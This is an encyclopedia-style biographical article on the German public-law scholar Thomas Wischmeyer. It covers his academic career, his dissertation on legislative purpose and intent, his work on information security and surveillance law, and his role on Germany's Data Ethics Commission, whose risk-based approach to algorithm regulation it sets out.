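# Thomas Wischmeyer: career and work on public law, digitalization and artificial intelligence

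## Education and academic posts in Freiburg, Bielefeld and Berlin

Thomas Wischmeyer (born 1983) is a German legal scholar who works on constitutional and administrative law and on how the state deals with digital technology, including artificial intelligence (AI). He holds the chair for "Public Law especially Administrative Law II" (the English title on his university page) at the Faculty of Law of Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin. He previously taught at Bielefeld University, as a junior professor from 2017 and as a full professor from August 2020.

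Public law is the law of the state and its dealings with citizens, chiefly constitutional and administrative law. Constitutional law covers the organs of the state, such as parliament and government, and the fundamental rights that bind them. Administrative law governs the daily work of public authorities. It determines, for example, when an office may refuse a building permit, what a police officer may order, and how the people affected can contest such decisions. German law faculties teach public law as one of three main subjects, alongside private law and criminal law. They appoint professors to chairs with a named field, so the names of Wischmeyer's posts are a fair guide to what each university hired him to do.

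### Studies, state examinations and the Federal Constitutional Court

Wischmeyer studied law at the universities of Freiburg, Kraków and Lausanne from 2002 to 2008. His *Curriculum Vitae* of February 2018 lists scholarships for these years from the German National Academic Foundation, the German Academic Exchange Service and a programme of the state of Bavaria. His first two publications, both on criminal law, appeared in 2006. One dealt with a defence lawyer's access to the client, the other with the reform of criminal sanctions in England and Wales.

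To qualify as a lawyer in Germany, candidates must pass two state examinations, with a practical traineeship in between. Courts, ministries, large firms and faculties all consider the grades throughout a lawyer's career. Wischmeyer passed the first examination, at the end of his university course, on 30 January 2008. He ranked first in Freiburg, and the law faculty gave him its Konrad Hesse Prize for the best result.

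During the traineeship (Referendariat), candidates spend about two years working in several branches of legal work. Wischmeyer did his in the district of the Higher Regional Court of Karlsruhe. He worked at the District Court in Freiburg, the public prosecutor's office in Lörrach, the Federal Constitutional Court and the law firm Freshfields in Berlin. On 12 April 2010 he passed the second state examination, which qualifies candidates to become judges or practising lawyers.

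In the same year he returned as a law clerk (Wissenschaftlicher Mitarbeiter, roughly "research associate") to the Federal Constitutional Court in Karlsruhe, which can strike down statutes that violate the Basic Law, Germany's constitution. Clerks help the judges prepare cases. Young scholars of public law prize the post because most of the constitutional law that German professors write about comes from the court's decisions.

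### Doctorate in Freiburg, research at Yale and New York University

Wischmeyer wrote his doctorate at Freiburg between 2010 and 2014 under Andreas Voßkuhle, who was then president of the Federal Constitutional Court. German law allows the court's judges to continue teaching law at a university, and Voßkuhle had held his Freiburg chair since 1999. He joined the court as vice-president in May 2008, became president in March 2010 and left in June 2020, according to his biography in the 2025 interim report (*Zwischenbericht*) of the Initiative für einen handlungsfähigen Staat, a reform project that both men later worked on.

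Wischmeyer passed the oral examination for his doctorate on 21 May 2014 with the highest grade, *summa cum laude*. His thesis on the idea of purpose in law (the aim a law is said to pursue) won the faculty's prize for the best dissertation of the year. During the doctorate, he spent part of 2012 as a visiting researcher at Yale Law School. *Schriftenverzeichnis und Vorträge*, his list of publications and talks (Wischmeyer, 2025), includes a paper he gave there in December 2012 on governance by trust in European Union law. The subject became one of his early research interests, and in 2016 he published a long article in the *German Law Journal* on whether law can create trust between the courts of different member states.

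After his doctorate, Wischmeyer stayed in Freiburg from 2014 to 2017 as an Akademischer Rat auf Zeit, a fixed-term position for scholars who teach while writing their second book. Universität Bielefeld's *Prof. Dr. Thomas Wischmeyer* page lists this position in English as "assistant professor". Wischmeyer used the same English title for his later junior professorship, but the Freiburg position was not a professorship.

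In those years he taught standard public law subjects: the organisation of the state, fundamental rights, administrative procedure and police law. His research project was titled "Information Security", and the German Research Foundation, the country's main public funder of academic research, awarded him a three-year fellowship beginning in 2016. Bucerius Law School, a private law school in Hamburg, also commissioned him to report on how to reform its doctoral programme, and he delivered the 86-page report in January 2015.

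Wischmeyer continued to work with Voßkuhle after his doctorate. Between 2015 and 2021 the two published a short book on constitutional centrism, an essay on the lawyer in context, a chapter on German administrative law scholarship for an English-language handbook, and eight short pieces for *Juristische Schulung*, a journal for law students. The chapter deals with the "Neue Verwaltungsrechtswissenschaft", a reform movement whose adherents wanted to study how law steers the behaviour of authorities and citizens as well as how courts review decisions. Wischmeyer's later questions about software in public offices fit into that programme.

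In 2016 and 2017 he was an Emile Noël Fellow at the Jean Monnet Center of New York University School of Law, which researches European and international law. He presented his work on the regulation of information security to the other fellows in September 2016, and in November he spoke at the university's Deutsches Haus about data flows between Europe and the United States. He also joined the university's Privacy Research Group. By then he was focusing mainly on the law of data and computer systems, though he continued to work on general constitutional law.

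### The junior professorship and the chair in Bielefeld

Bielefeld's Faculty of Law appointed Wischmeyer to a tenure-track junior professorship in 2017. Germany introduced the junior professorship in 2002 as a second route to a permanent chair. The traditional route is the habilitation, a post-doctoral qualification usually based on a second major book. Critics complained that it kept scholars dependent on a senior professor until they were about forty. A junior professor teaches and researches independently from the start, for a limited term. "Tenure track" means the university promises a permanent professorship if the holder passes an evaluation.

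The German name of the post was "Juniorprofessur für Öffentliches Recht und Recht der Digitalisierung" (junior professorship of public law and the law of digitalization). Wischmeyer called it "Public Law and Information Law" in English. Information law is the older and narrower label, which lawyers use mainly for data protection, access to official documents and the state's handling of information. "Recht der Digitalisierung" can cover almost anything that computers change, and his CV lists information security, internet law and e-government among his specializations.

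Wischmeyer's first courses in Bielefeld were a seminar on secrecy and transparency in public law, in the winter of 2017/18, and the main lecture on fundamental rights the following term. In November 2017 he gave a talk in Bielefeld on the transparency of algorithms. In September 2018 he gave four lectures on law and digitalization at Beihang University in Beijing. As a junior professor he also sat on the Data Ethics Commission, a 16-member expert body that advised the German government on data and algorithms in 2018 and 2019.

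In August 2020 Bielefeld made him a full professor. The library database KrimDok, in its entry *Wischmeyer, Thomas 1983-*, lists the chair under the same German name as the junior professorship. This is consistent with a tenure-track promotion to a permanent post in the same field.

Freiburg awarded Wischmeyer his habilitation in 2022, two years after Bielefeld had given him the kind of post for which a habilitation traditionally qualifies candidates. A junior professorship makes this order possible, and the second book still carries prestige among German public lawyers even where it is not formally required. Wischmeyer's book, *Informationssicherheit*, appeared in 2023 in Jus Publicum, a Mohr Siebeck series that includes many public law habilitations. He had begun the project in Freiburg in 2014 and worked on it for most of a decade, at three employers or host institutions.

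Universität Bielefeld also lists him as a board member of its Institute of the Law of Intelligent Technology Systems (RiT, its German abbreviation). The institute studies the law on machines and software that can act with some independence, including AI and automated vehicles. In the same period he sat on the advisory board of the German chapter of the International Society of Public Law, an association of constitutional, administrative and international lawyers. He had spoken at the society's conferences since 2014.

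As a professor in Bielefeld, Wischmeyer has written on constitutional law as well as technology. From 2021 he co-authored *Staatsrecht I*, a textbook on the organisation of the state previously written by the constitutional lawyer Jörn Ipsen, with Ann-Katrin Kaufhold, a public lawyer in Munich. From the 35th edition in 2023, Wischmeyer and Kaufhold were the only named authors. From 2022 he also wrote about two dozen notes for *Juristische Schulung* on judgments of the federal and state constitutional courts, most of them about elections, parliaments and parties. In digital law, he has co-edited the journal *Recht Digital* since 2020 and the *European Review of Digital Administration & Law* since 2025.

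### The Initiative für einen handlungsfähigen Staat

During his last Bielefeld years, Wischmeyer took part in the "Initiative für einen handlungsfähigen Staat" (Initiative for an Effective State). The media manager Julia Jäkel, the former federal ministers Thomas de Maizière and Peer Steinbrück, and Voßkuhle founded it in the summer of 2024. Stiftung Mercator names itself and three other private foundations as the funders in *Launch of initiative for an effective state*. Federal President Frank-Walter Steinmeier was its patron. The founders wanted proposals on how the German state could work effectively again, and they looked for conditions that make reforms succeed, leaving aside the content of pension or tax policy.

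About 50 experts met in seven working groups. Wischmeyer was the only professor among the members of the group on the digital state, which Jäkel and de Maizière led. The other members were Claudia Plattner, the president of Germany's federal office for information security; Constanze Kurz, a spokeswoman for the hacker association Chaos Computer Club; Ralf Kleindiek, a lawyer and former state secretary; Rolf Schumann, the digital chief of the retail company Schwarz Group; and Sabine Vogt, a former director at the Federal Criminal Police Office.

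The interim report of March 2025 contains 30 recommendations, three of them on the digital state and its administration. The founders called for a federal ministry for digital affairs and administration, a new personnel culture and a reform of the structure of federal authorities, and new rules on digital cooperation between the federation and the states (Länder). Wischmeyer had written a commentary on Article 91c of the Basic Law, which governs this cooperation on information technology. In a separate recommendation on data protection, the founders asked for fewer responsible bodies, a smaller scope and looser rules.

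Wischmeyer was an adviser, and none of this can be counted as his own programme. The four founders stated that they alone were responsible for the interim report, and they published no record of who had argued for what in the groups.

The founders of the Initiative für einen handlungsfähigen Staat handed their final report to Steinmeier on 14 July 2025, according to *Strengthening trust in the democratic process* (2025), a news item on a German website about citizens' assemblies. In the report, the initiative declared its work finished. The founders judged that the new government's coalition agreement had taken up most of their recommendations, but added that everything now depended on carrying the plans out.

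### The chair in Berlin and the Weizenbaum Institute

Wischmeyer probably moved to Humboldt in the second half of 2025, though the university's pages on him give no date. The final report of July 2025 still lists him at Bielefeld, and its editors had updated at least part of the list of members, since it shows another expert with a new employer. He was teaching in Berlin by the winter semester of 2025/26, which began in October, and the Berlin faculty's website has his publication list of October 2025.

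The law faculty's *Prof. Dr. Thomas Wischmeyer* page gives the chair's German name as "Öffentliches Recht, insbesondere Verwaltungsrecht II". The holder covers public law as a whole, with administrative law as the main field. The name no longer includes "Digitalisierung" (digitalization), but Wischmeyer still teaches in that area. For his first documented Berlin semester, Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin's *Lehrveranstaltungen von Prof. Dr. Thomas Wischmeyer* page lists two lecture courses, one on the organisation of the state for students in the basic part of the degree and one on data and information law for those who specialize in the field.

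Wischmeyer already had ties to Berlin. He had presented papers to the Humboldt colloquium on public law and theory in 2014 and 2018, and from 2018 he belonged to a group of younger scholars at the city's Institute for Advanced Study. Since 2016 he had also been an associate editor of *Verfassungsblog*, a Berlin-based site on constitutional law.

Besides holding his chair, Wischmeyer is an associate researcher at the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, which studies digitalization and society. He belongs to its research group on norm setting and decision processes. According to the institute's page *Prof. Dr. Thomas Wischmeyer*, his task there is to find out how public administrations can use complex digital models and computer simulations productively and lawfully. For example, an authority might simulate traffic or flooding before it approves a plan. Lawyers must then determine how far officials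 may rely on the result and what a court can check afterwards. Wischmeyer combines legal analysis with administrative science, technology studies and economics to answer such questions.

His Berlin research also includes purely constitutional work. The *Prof. Thomas Peter Alban Wischmeyer* entry in Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin's research portal lists a comparative project, running from December 2025 to August 2026, on unwritten constitutional norms and principles. Courts and politicians treat these rules as part of the constitution although its text does not contain them. Wischmeyer wrote about the German debate on them for *Verfassungsblog* in July 2024, while still at Bielefeld.

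## The dissertation on purposes in law

In 2015, Mohr Siebeck published Wischmeyer's Freiburg dissertation as a 487-page book, *Zwecke im Recht des Verfassungsstaates* ("Purposes in the Law of the Constitutional State"). Lawyers speak of a law's purpose every day, but legal theorists have been uneasy about this since the late nineteenth century. Wischmeyer asked whether lawyers can justify this practice, and his answer depends on who sets the purposes.

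### How a purpose can decide a case

A law's purpose matters most when its wording leaves a case open. Suppose a German state passes a one-sentence law: "Families with children pay half price in state museums." A grandfather arrives with his granddaughter, who lives with her parents in another town. "Family" can mean people who share a household or relatives in general, so the wording doesn't settle whether the two pay half price.

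The judge has to know the law's purpose to decide what the grandfather pays. If parliament wanted to relieve parents of some of the cost of raising children, he pays full price, because he does not bear that cost, but if it wanted more children to see museums, he pays half, because he is doing what the law is meant to encourage.

Suppose that 70 members of the state parliament voted for the bill. Some wanted to help parents, others wanted more people to visit museums, many followed their party, and a few had not read it. Parliament has no mind of its own, so the judge cannot find the answer by asking what parliament intended.

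Wischmeyer argues that law can properly be understood in terms of agency, and that parliamentary legislation shows signs of collective intentionality, the capacity of a group to pursue an aim together. He rejects two objections that theorists raise to talk of legislative intent. Some call it a reification, in which lawyers treat an abstraction as if it were a person with wishes. Others call it an unnecessary fiction, since a judge who invokes the legislator's intent could just as well give her own reasons openly.

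German lawyers have long argued about this as a question of method. Under the "subjective theory", a judge should find out what the historical legislator wanted, while under the "objective theory" she should ask what the statute reasonably means today, regardless of what its makers intended. The debate has shifted back and forth between the two. Fleischer (2011) asked in *Rechtsvergleichende Beobachtungen zur Rolle der Gesetzesmaterialien bei der Gesetzesauslegung* whether Germany had gone from the subjective theory to the objective one "and back".

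### From Jhering to the "teleological epoch"

The first part of the book is a history of purpose in German legal thought. Older writers on the state assumed that it had a given purpose, such as the security or happiness of its subjects. During the nineteenth century this doctrine fell into crisis, and lawyers came to see the state as an actor that sets its own purposes and writes them into law. Wischmeyer follows this change in five short studies, including one on judges and another on the metaphors of the state as a machine, an organism and a person.

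He then sorts the ideas of purpose by what they imply about order, the subject (whoever has the purpose) and normativity (binding force). Some writers believed that purposes belong to an order that exists before any law, while others thought that people create order by making law for a purpose. The writers also disagreed about who the subject is and why its purpose should bind anyone else.

Rudolf von Jhering (1818–1892) made purpose a central topic with *Der Zweck im Recht*, published in two volumes in 1877 and 1883. Its motto was that purpose is the creator of all law. Jhering had made his name with a very different approach, in which lawyers derived answers from legal concepts, and the story of his "conversion" was widely repeated. Wischmeyer questions this story and reads the work as a document of a crisis in legal thinking and an attempt to mediate. Jhering used "purpose" to mean both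 the aim of a person who acts and an objective order that works through society as a kind of "social mechanics". This made it hard for him to explain who holds a purpose that a whole society pursues.

The leading public lawyers before Georg Jellinek (1851–1911), above all Paul Laband, wanted a strictly legal method and attacked arguments from purpose, although Wischmeyer finds such arguments in Laband's own work. Jellinek, a public lawyer who taught in Heidelberg, gave the concept of purpose a new basis by tying it to action. He treated law as something people do to achieve an aim.

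This also gave Jellinek an account of the state as a "Zweckeinheit", a unity of purpose, in which many people form one body because they lastingly pursue common aims. He rejected both the view of some contemporaries that the state was a living organism and the view of others that its unity was a fiction of lawyers. He no longer claimed that the state had an objective purpose with binding force, and justified it by the functions it performs. Wischmeyer's later account of parliament resembles this position. He too looks for a group that acts, without assuming a mind above its members or treating the group as an invention.

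Wischmeyer uses "teleological epoch" ("teleological" means "concerned with purposes") for the period when purpose became a popular formula for legal reform. The free law movement invoked purpose to demand more freedom for judges. The jurisprudence of interests, a more pragmatic school, asked which conflict of interests a statute was meant to settle, and how. Later authors used the word "purpose" so loosely that it is hard to find a common doctrine in their work. Wischmeyer describes vagueness as part of the programme, which helps explain why reformers with different aims could use the same word.

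### Lawmaking as the setting of purposes

The second part covers the law of the present constitutional state. Wischmeyer argues that one can speak of purposes there only in the plural. A democratic parliament may pursue many aims within the limits of the constitution, and a new majority may pursue others after the next election. In such a state, a purpose has legal weight because somebody with the authority to set it has done so.

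Wischmeyer distinguishes three things lawyers can mean by "purpose": a reason that ought to count in law, a standard for examining social reality, or a sign that somebody acted intentionally. In the case of the museum law, a lawyer who says that children should have access to culture is giving a reason. One who asks whether half-price tickets really bring in more children is examining effects, and one who points out that parliament wanted more young visitors is describing an intention. All three may say "the purpose of the law is to bring children into museums", but they need different evidence for it. Wischmeyer is therefore sceptical of any search for "the" purpose of a law.

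The third use is the difficult one because it requires an actor who intends something. Wischmeyer discusses objections from public choice theory, which applies economic models to politics. In this view, members of parliament pursue their own interests, such as re-election, and a statute results from their bargaining.

Adding up their preferences also creates a logical problem. Three factions of equal size might have to choose between half price for families (A), free entry for school classes (B) and no change (C). The first faction ranks the options A, B, C, the second ranks them B, C, A, and the third ranks them C, A, B. In pairwise votes, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two factions to one. The result depends on the order in which parliament votes, so it is difficult to call any of the options the will of the majority.

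Wischmeyer replies that public choice scholars use a narrow concept of intention. They look for it in individuals and find only individual aims. Philosophers who study social groups use a wider concept. Two people who carry a sofa upstairs have a joint aim, even if one does it for money and the other as a favour. Neither could describe what they are doing without saying "we". On this model, the 70 members can have different motives and still pass a museum law together to achieve something. The voting paradox is compatible with this, since it shows that parliament might have adopted a different plan under different rules, which is also true of many individual decisions.

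He also argues that to say a group acted intentionally is to hold it responsible for what it did, as people already do with companies and governments. In a democracy, voters need to be able to treat a statute as parliament's act, which would make little sense if parliament did not pass laws intentionally.

Wischmeyer limits the claim by analysing the legislator as an actor that is "(also)" collectively intentional. This leaves room for the bargaining that political scientists describe.

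In the same part he examines debates in which lawyers set purpose against law. In the debate on "measure statutes", laws passed to achieve a specific result, the constitutional lawyer Ernst Forsthoff contrasted such measures with genuine legal norms. Others borrowed from the sociology of organizations the distinction between conditional rules, which specify what an authority must do if certain facts exist, and goal-oriented rules, which set an aim and are common in planning law. Many concluded that goal-oriented rules give officials special freedom. Wischmeyer considers the distinction unstable. In his view, "purpose" is often a code word in these debates, and the real dispute is about how much leeway parliament or the administration should have.

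### The charge of an "intentional fallacy"

Wischmeyer himself asks whether the democratic idea of lawmaking rests on an "intentional fallacy". The phrase comes from literary criticism, where William Wimsatt and Monroe Beardsley used it in 1946 against critics who judge a poem by what its author meant to write. The objection to statutory purposes is similar: parliament enacts a text, and what its members hoped to achieve with it is irrelevant.

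The comparison with literature is weak, however. Neuner (2017), in *Rezension*, a review of a volume on legislative materials edited by Fleischer, cites the ministry official Ulrich Seibert's point that a novel has to produce ever new readings, while interpreting a statute is a categorically different task. A court must also reach a result. If the judge in the museum case refuses to consider what parliament wanted, she has to choose for herself between helping parents and attracting children.

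A second version of the charge is harder to answer. A text can seem to have a purpose that nobody actually had. Collective intentionality explains how a parliament can have a common aim, but it cannot prove that parliament had one in a given case. Parties sometimes agree on vague wording because they disagree about what it should achieve, and each hopes that the courts will later take its side. Their common intention may then go no further than the words. Wischmeyer's theory is therefore most convincing where evidence outside the text shows what parliament was trying to do.

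### Which documents a judge may use

German courts look for this evidence in the legislative materials (Gesetzesmaterialien), the documents produced as a bill passes through parliament. Wischmeyer discussed them at the end of his last main chapter and then in "Der 'Wille des Gesetzgebers'" (The "Will of the Legislator"), the first article in the JuristenZeitung issue of 16 October 2015.

The article also criticises the "pact theory", which Fleischer defends. Ministry officials draft and explain most bills, committee specialists go through the details, and the other members vote. According to the pact theory, members who pass a bill without objecting adopt the explanations that came with it. Neuner lists Wischmeyer as a critic who wants to understand the legislator's will as a "collectively intentional activity" instead. The two approaches favour many of the same documents, but they differ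 on why a judge should respect them, since the pact theory relies on members' tacit consent to other people's reasons while Wischmeyer starts from what parliament does as a group.

Sow (2018), in *Der Gesetzgeberwille als Grenze richterlicher Rechtsfortbildung*, summarizes Wischmeyer's tests for usable materials, which must be representative, transparent and consistent. They must also hold a key position, meaning they document particular intermediate steps of the legislative procedure. As a rule, only the original bill with its explanatory memorandum, the official comments on it, and the responsible committee's recommendation and report meet these tests.

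Suppose the memorandum to the museum law says that the discount is meant to bring more children into museums, and the committee report repeats this. In the debate, one member said she was voting for the law to help hard-pressed parents. Her speech is public, but it represents only her own view. The judge should rely on the memorandum and the report, so the grandfather pays half.

A judgment on employment contracts shows the practical effect such rules can have. German law lets employers hire people for a fixed term without an objective reason, unless the employee has worked for the same employer "already before". The Federal Labour Court had decided that an earlier job counted only if it had ended less than three years before the new one began. On 6 June 2018 the Federal Constitutional Court rejected this reading and held that the statute in principle rules out such a contract after any earlier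 job with the same employer. Because the wording did not settle the matter, the judges consulted the legislative materials. They held that courts may not ignore the clearly recognizable will of the legislator and replace it with a model of their own.

The Constitutional Court relied on the government's bill and the papers of the lead committee. It set aside the expert hearing, the position of the Christian Democratic members and a recommendation from a committee of the Bundesrat, the chamber of the states, because none of these was reflected in the statute. Sow observed that the court's list of usable materials largely matches Wischmeyer's. This does not prove that Wischmeyer influenced the court. Sow also had an indirect link to Wischmeyer, since he worked at the Hamburg chair of Christian Bumke, who had taught a seminar on legislative intent with Wischmeyer in 2017. Still, the case shows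 that a court can reach a definite result with tests of this kind.

It was also a fairly easy case, because the materials were clear. Sow warned that the method would still have to be shown to work under worse conditions. Christian Waldhoff, a constitutional lawyer who contributed to Fleischer's volume, similarly argues that the search fails where no historical will can be found. A sceptic could go further and argue that, because Wischmeyer's tests select documents largely by their place in the procedure, a judge could apply them just as well if she regarded the "will of the legislator" as a useful fiction. The theory of collective intention would then add a reason to follow the documents but would not change the result.

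Other countries have set different limits on the use of legislative history. English courts long refused to consult parliamentary debates, partly to protect free speech in parliament from criticism by judges. They relaxed the rule only in 1992, in *Pepper v Hart*, and the decision remains controversial. In the United States, some lawyers consider the use of legislative history unconstitutional.

### Prize and reception

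The dissertation won the Carl von Rotteck Prize, a faculty prize in Freiburg. The constitutional theorist Carsten Bäcker reviewed the book in the journal *Die öffentliche Verwaltung*, according to the University of Bayreuth's record of Bäcker (2016). Wischmeyer also lists reviews in two other journals, including the *Savigny-Zeitschrift*, a leading journal of legal history.

The book did not settle the debate on legislative materials. Neuner, who knew the 2015 article, wrote in 2017 that the "great" monograph on the subject was still missing. In *Gesetzesmaterialien und Wille des Gesetzgebers*, Frieling (2017) set out groups of cases in which declarations of legislative intent are binding. Wischmeyer reviewed Frieling's book for the *Zeitschrift für Gesetzgebung*.

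## From information security to AI regulation

Wischmeyer came to artificial intelligence through information security, the protection of computer systems and data against failure, manipulation and unauthorized access. He began his Freiburg project on information security in 2014, three years before his first listed talk on AI.

### The Freiburg project on information security

For a long time, governments largely left computer security to the people who made and used computers. But an attack often harms somebody else. For example, criminals can take over thousands of cheap internet routers that have a security flaw and use them together to take a hospital's network offline. The routers still work, so neither the company that sells them nor its customers have much reason to pay for a safer model.

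Wischmeyer wanted the state to do more. He published an article in a Freiburg university newspaper under the headline that the state could no longer stay on the sidelines. In September 2015, he presented his project to young internet researchers in Berlin as "Leviathan in the 21st Century". The title alludes to Thomas Hobbes, who argued in 1651 that people submit to a sovereign in return for protection. That November, according to his CV, Wischmeyer also wrote about "simulated security" for the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*.

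Lawmakers were also taking up information security at the time. The German IT Security Act of July 2015 requires operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and waterworks, to keep their systems secure by the current state of the art and to report serious disruptions to the Federal Office for Information Security. The European Union's NIS Directive (on network and information security) of July 2016 required all member states to introduce similar duties, including for online marketplaces, search engines and cloud services.

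Wischmeyer analysed both laws in a 2017 article for the journal *Die Verwaltung* as elements of an "Ordnungsrecht" for the information society. This is the German term for the law under which authorities prevent dangers to the public, for example by inspecting restaurants or closing unsafe buildings. On this view, an authority can act against a waterworks that runs outdated software before any damage occurs, much as it can against a restaurant with a dirty kitchen.

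The comparison is limited because an inspector can see a dirty kitchen, but even the manufacturer may not know about a flaw in software. Authorities therefore depend on what operators tell them, which is why both laws impose duties to report incidents.

### The book on American surveillance law

States can also threaten data security. In 2017 Wischmeyer published *Überwachung ohne Grenzen* ("Surveillance Without Borders"), a book on the legal basis of intelligence work in the United States. The subject had been controversial in Germany since 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former National Security Agency (NSA) contractor, revealed how much of the world's communication the agency was collecting.

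The US Constitution limits searches of Americans' communications but gives foreigners abroad little or no protection. A 2008 statute lets the NSA make American companies hand over the messages of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each person. A 1981 presidential order covers most of what the agency collects abroad by itself.

In its *Schrems* judgment of October 2015, the EU's Court of Justice struck down the arrangement under which many European companies had been sending personal data to the United States. The court required other countries to offer protection essentially equivalent to that in the EU. At a conference in Copenhagen in July 2017, Wischmeyer called *Schrems* a "dead end" and spoke of a "false premise" in the court's case law on data transfers.

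### First talks and publications on AI

On 2 November 2017 Wischmeyer spoke in Tübingen about regulating artificial intelligence, and on 17 November in Bielefeld about the transparency of algorithms. These are the first talks on AI in his list. The subject was still new to him, and he did not include AI among his specializations in the CV he wrote three months later.

The 2018 article "Regulierung intelligenter Systeme" ("Regulating Intelligent Systems") was his first long publication on AI. It takes up 66 pages of *Archiv des öffentlichen Rechts*, one of the main German journals of public law, and deals largely with how to make such systems transparent and open to review. A Chinese translation followed in 2021 and a Japanese one in 2022. In March 2018 he spoke in Hannover to a society for robotics and AI law about governments and authorities that act through AI. He turned the talk into a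 handbook chapter in 2020.

The step from information security to AI was fairly short. In both fields, companies and authorities rely on systems they do not fully understand, and the state has to decide what precautions to demand before something goes wrong.

In 2020 Wischmeyer and Timo Rademacher, another public lawyer, edited *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, an English-language volume published by Springer. The first part covers problems that most AI systems raise, such as data protection, discrimination and transparency, and the second covers particular fields, including social media, financial markets, healthcare, policing and taxation. Wischmeyer wrote the chapter on transparency. The EU had not yet proposed a law on AI, so the contributors worked mainly with existing law. They asked, for example, how far the rules against discrimination can deal with a program that picks up biases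 from its data.

### The Data Ethics Commission

In their coalition agreement of early 2018, Germany's governing parties promised a commission on data, algorithms and AI. The government appointed its members, including Wischmeyer, on 18 July 2018, according to the Federal Ministry of the Interior and Community's *Data Ethics Commission* page. They began work on 4 September and had about a year to complete it. On 27 September, Wischmeyer explained to a working group of the economics ministry's industry platform what data ethics is.

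Marit Hansen, a computer scientist and member of the commission, described how it worked in an article for FIfF-Kommunikation's *Wer verantwortet Künstliche Intelligenz?* (2020). Despite the commission's name, few members had solid training in ethics, and lawyers were the largest group. The members were unpaid and met for at least two days every month. Hansen observed that people agree quickly on abstract principles, so the commission used concrete scenarios to find out where its members differed.

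On 23 October 2019 the commission presented a 240-page opinion with 75 recommendations. The first 35 concern data, and most of the others concern algorithmic systems, the commission's broad term for software that makes or supports decisions, with or without machine learning. The co-chair Wendehorst (2021) gave a practical reason for this term in *The Commission's Proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Act*. She considered it pointless to argue about the definition of AI, because the legal and ethical consequences depend more on whether such a system is in use than on how its developers created the algorithm.

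The Data Ethics Commission, in German Datenethikkommission, wanted the rules to become stricter as the potential for harm increases. It defined this potential as a combination of how likely damage is and how severe it would be. Severity depends, for example, on which rights are at stake and how many people the system affects. The likelihood of damage depends partly on how much of the decision the software takes over. The commission distinguished five levels:

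| Level | Potential for harm | Proposed measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None or low | No special rules, only the general quality requirements for all products |
| 2 | Some | For example, transparency duties, a published risk assessment, and inspections or audits |
| 3 | Regular or clear | In addition, for example, official approval before use |
| 4 | Considerable | In addition, for example, a live interface through which an authority can monitor the system continuously |
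| 5 | Unacceptable | A complete or partial ban |

At level 4, the commission was also prepared to make operators publish the factors in a calculation and their weights, the underlying data, and the decision model.

The commission's example for level 1 was the algorithm in a drinks machine. Its example for level 2 was an online shop that adjusts prices to supply and demand but not to individual customers. The commission thought that such a system usually has little potential for harm but can hide discrimination, for instance by charging more for products that mainly women buy. Unlike the owner of the drinks machine, the shop would have to tell customers that software sets the prices, and it might have to publish a risk assessment.

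The commission proposed putting the basic rules into a single EU regulation for all sectors, with more specific laws for individual sectors below it.

### Industry's objections and the commission's reasons

Bitkom (2020), the association of Germany's digital industry, called the opinion an important contribution but warned of overregulation. It asked whether everything more dangerous than a drinks machine would need supervision if such a machine was the standard for harmless software. It also thought regulating a shop for following supply and demand was excessive.

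Bitkom overstated its case in places. It wrote that even vending machines and washing machines would need regulation, although the commission had put the drinks machine on the level without special rules. Wendehorst later stressed that most algorithmic systems need no regulation. The commission's definition also includes the likelihood of harm, though Bitkom complained that the commission did not seem to consider it.

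Bitkom's other objections are harder to dismiss. A company cannot tell from words such as "some", "clear" and "considerable" whether its software belongs on level 2, 3 or 4, and Bitkom asked who would decide. Developers often build an algorithm for one purpose and later reuse it for another, so the original level may no longer fit. Bitkom also argued that one should always compare an algorithm with what happens without it, since people make mistakes and discriminate too.

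As an alternative, Bitkom suggested three categories of use. The law would permit harmless uses and ban critical ones. Companies could pursue uses in between if they took adequate precautions, ideally under a code of conduct for their sector.

In the Science Media Center's *Abschlussbericht der Datenethikkommission* (2019), a collection of expert comments, some independent scholars also had doubts about the levels. A professor from Paderborn supported the risk-based approach but was not sure that five simple levels could capture such complexity. A scholar from Münster asked whether regulators should examine the algorithm or the data when a system's behaviour depends on the data.

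The Datenethikkommission argued that ethical principles cannot replace law, particularly where fundamental rights are at stake and a democratically elected legislature has to decide. It also considered data protection law insufficient, because software can cause financial loss, injury or discrimination without processing personal data. The commission shared industry's worry that rigid, detailed laws could slow innovation. It tried to use its graduated levels to concentrate the burden on systems that could do serious harm.

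The Federation of German Industries had a seat on the commission, and all members adopted the recommendations by consensus, according to Hansen's article in FIfF-Kommunikation. Industry was therefore not united against the opinion. The consensus also means that Wischmeyer supported the recommendations, but not that he proposed any particular one. In 2019, he and Eva Herzog published an article on the wider subject, "Digitale Ethik in der Demokratie" ("Digital Ethics in Democracy").

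The opinion had less effect on German policy than some of its supporters had hoped. On the day it was published, the federal data protection commissioner (BfDI) expressed hope in a press release, *Report of the Data Ethics Commission strengthens Data Protection* (2019), that the government would use the findings as guiding principles. The BfDI later told the Bundestag that hardly any of the commission's more far-reaching proposals had been included in the government's data strategy.

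Wendehorst found that the AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021, generally reflected many of the German commission's points, including the risk-based approach and the broad definition of AI. It also used a similar pyramid in similar colours. But she saw important differences too. Under the proposal, companies could assess most high-risk systems themselves, and the people affected had no right to an explanation (the final act of 2024 added a limited one). The similarities do not prove that the EU took the idea from Germany.

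### The habilitation book *Informationssicherheit*

In his 2023 habilitation book, *Informationssicherheit* ("Information Security"), Wischmeyer treats the security of computer systems as a problem of public law. One difficulty is attribution, the subject of a talk he gave at a Max Planck Institute in Bonn in November 2022. Suppose criminals encrypt a hospital's patient records and demand a ransom. An employee had clicked on a link, the hospital had not installed an update, and the software company had sold a flawed program. The legal question is which of them should have prevented the attack, and what the state should have required of them beforehand.

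The state may also have known about the flaw. Police and intelligence services use security flaws to get into suspects' phones and computers. If they report a flaw to the manufacturer, everyone's devices become safer, but the authorities can no longer use it. If they keep it secret, criminals may discover it too. In 2017 attackers spread the WannaCry malware around the world using a method that had leaked from the NSA, and it disrupted British hospitals.

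The Federal Constitutional Court held in June 2021 that the state has a duty to help protect users against attacks through unknown flaws. Authorities need not report every flaw immediately, but the law must ensure that they weigh the danger to users against the benefit for investigations. Wischmeyer gave a talk in Trier in January 2023 on security flaws that the state tolerates, and in 2024 he published a chapter on how authorities should manage them.

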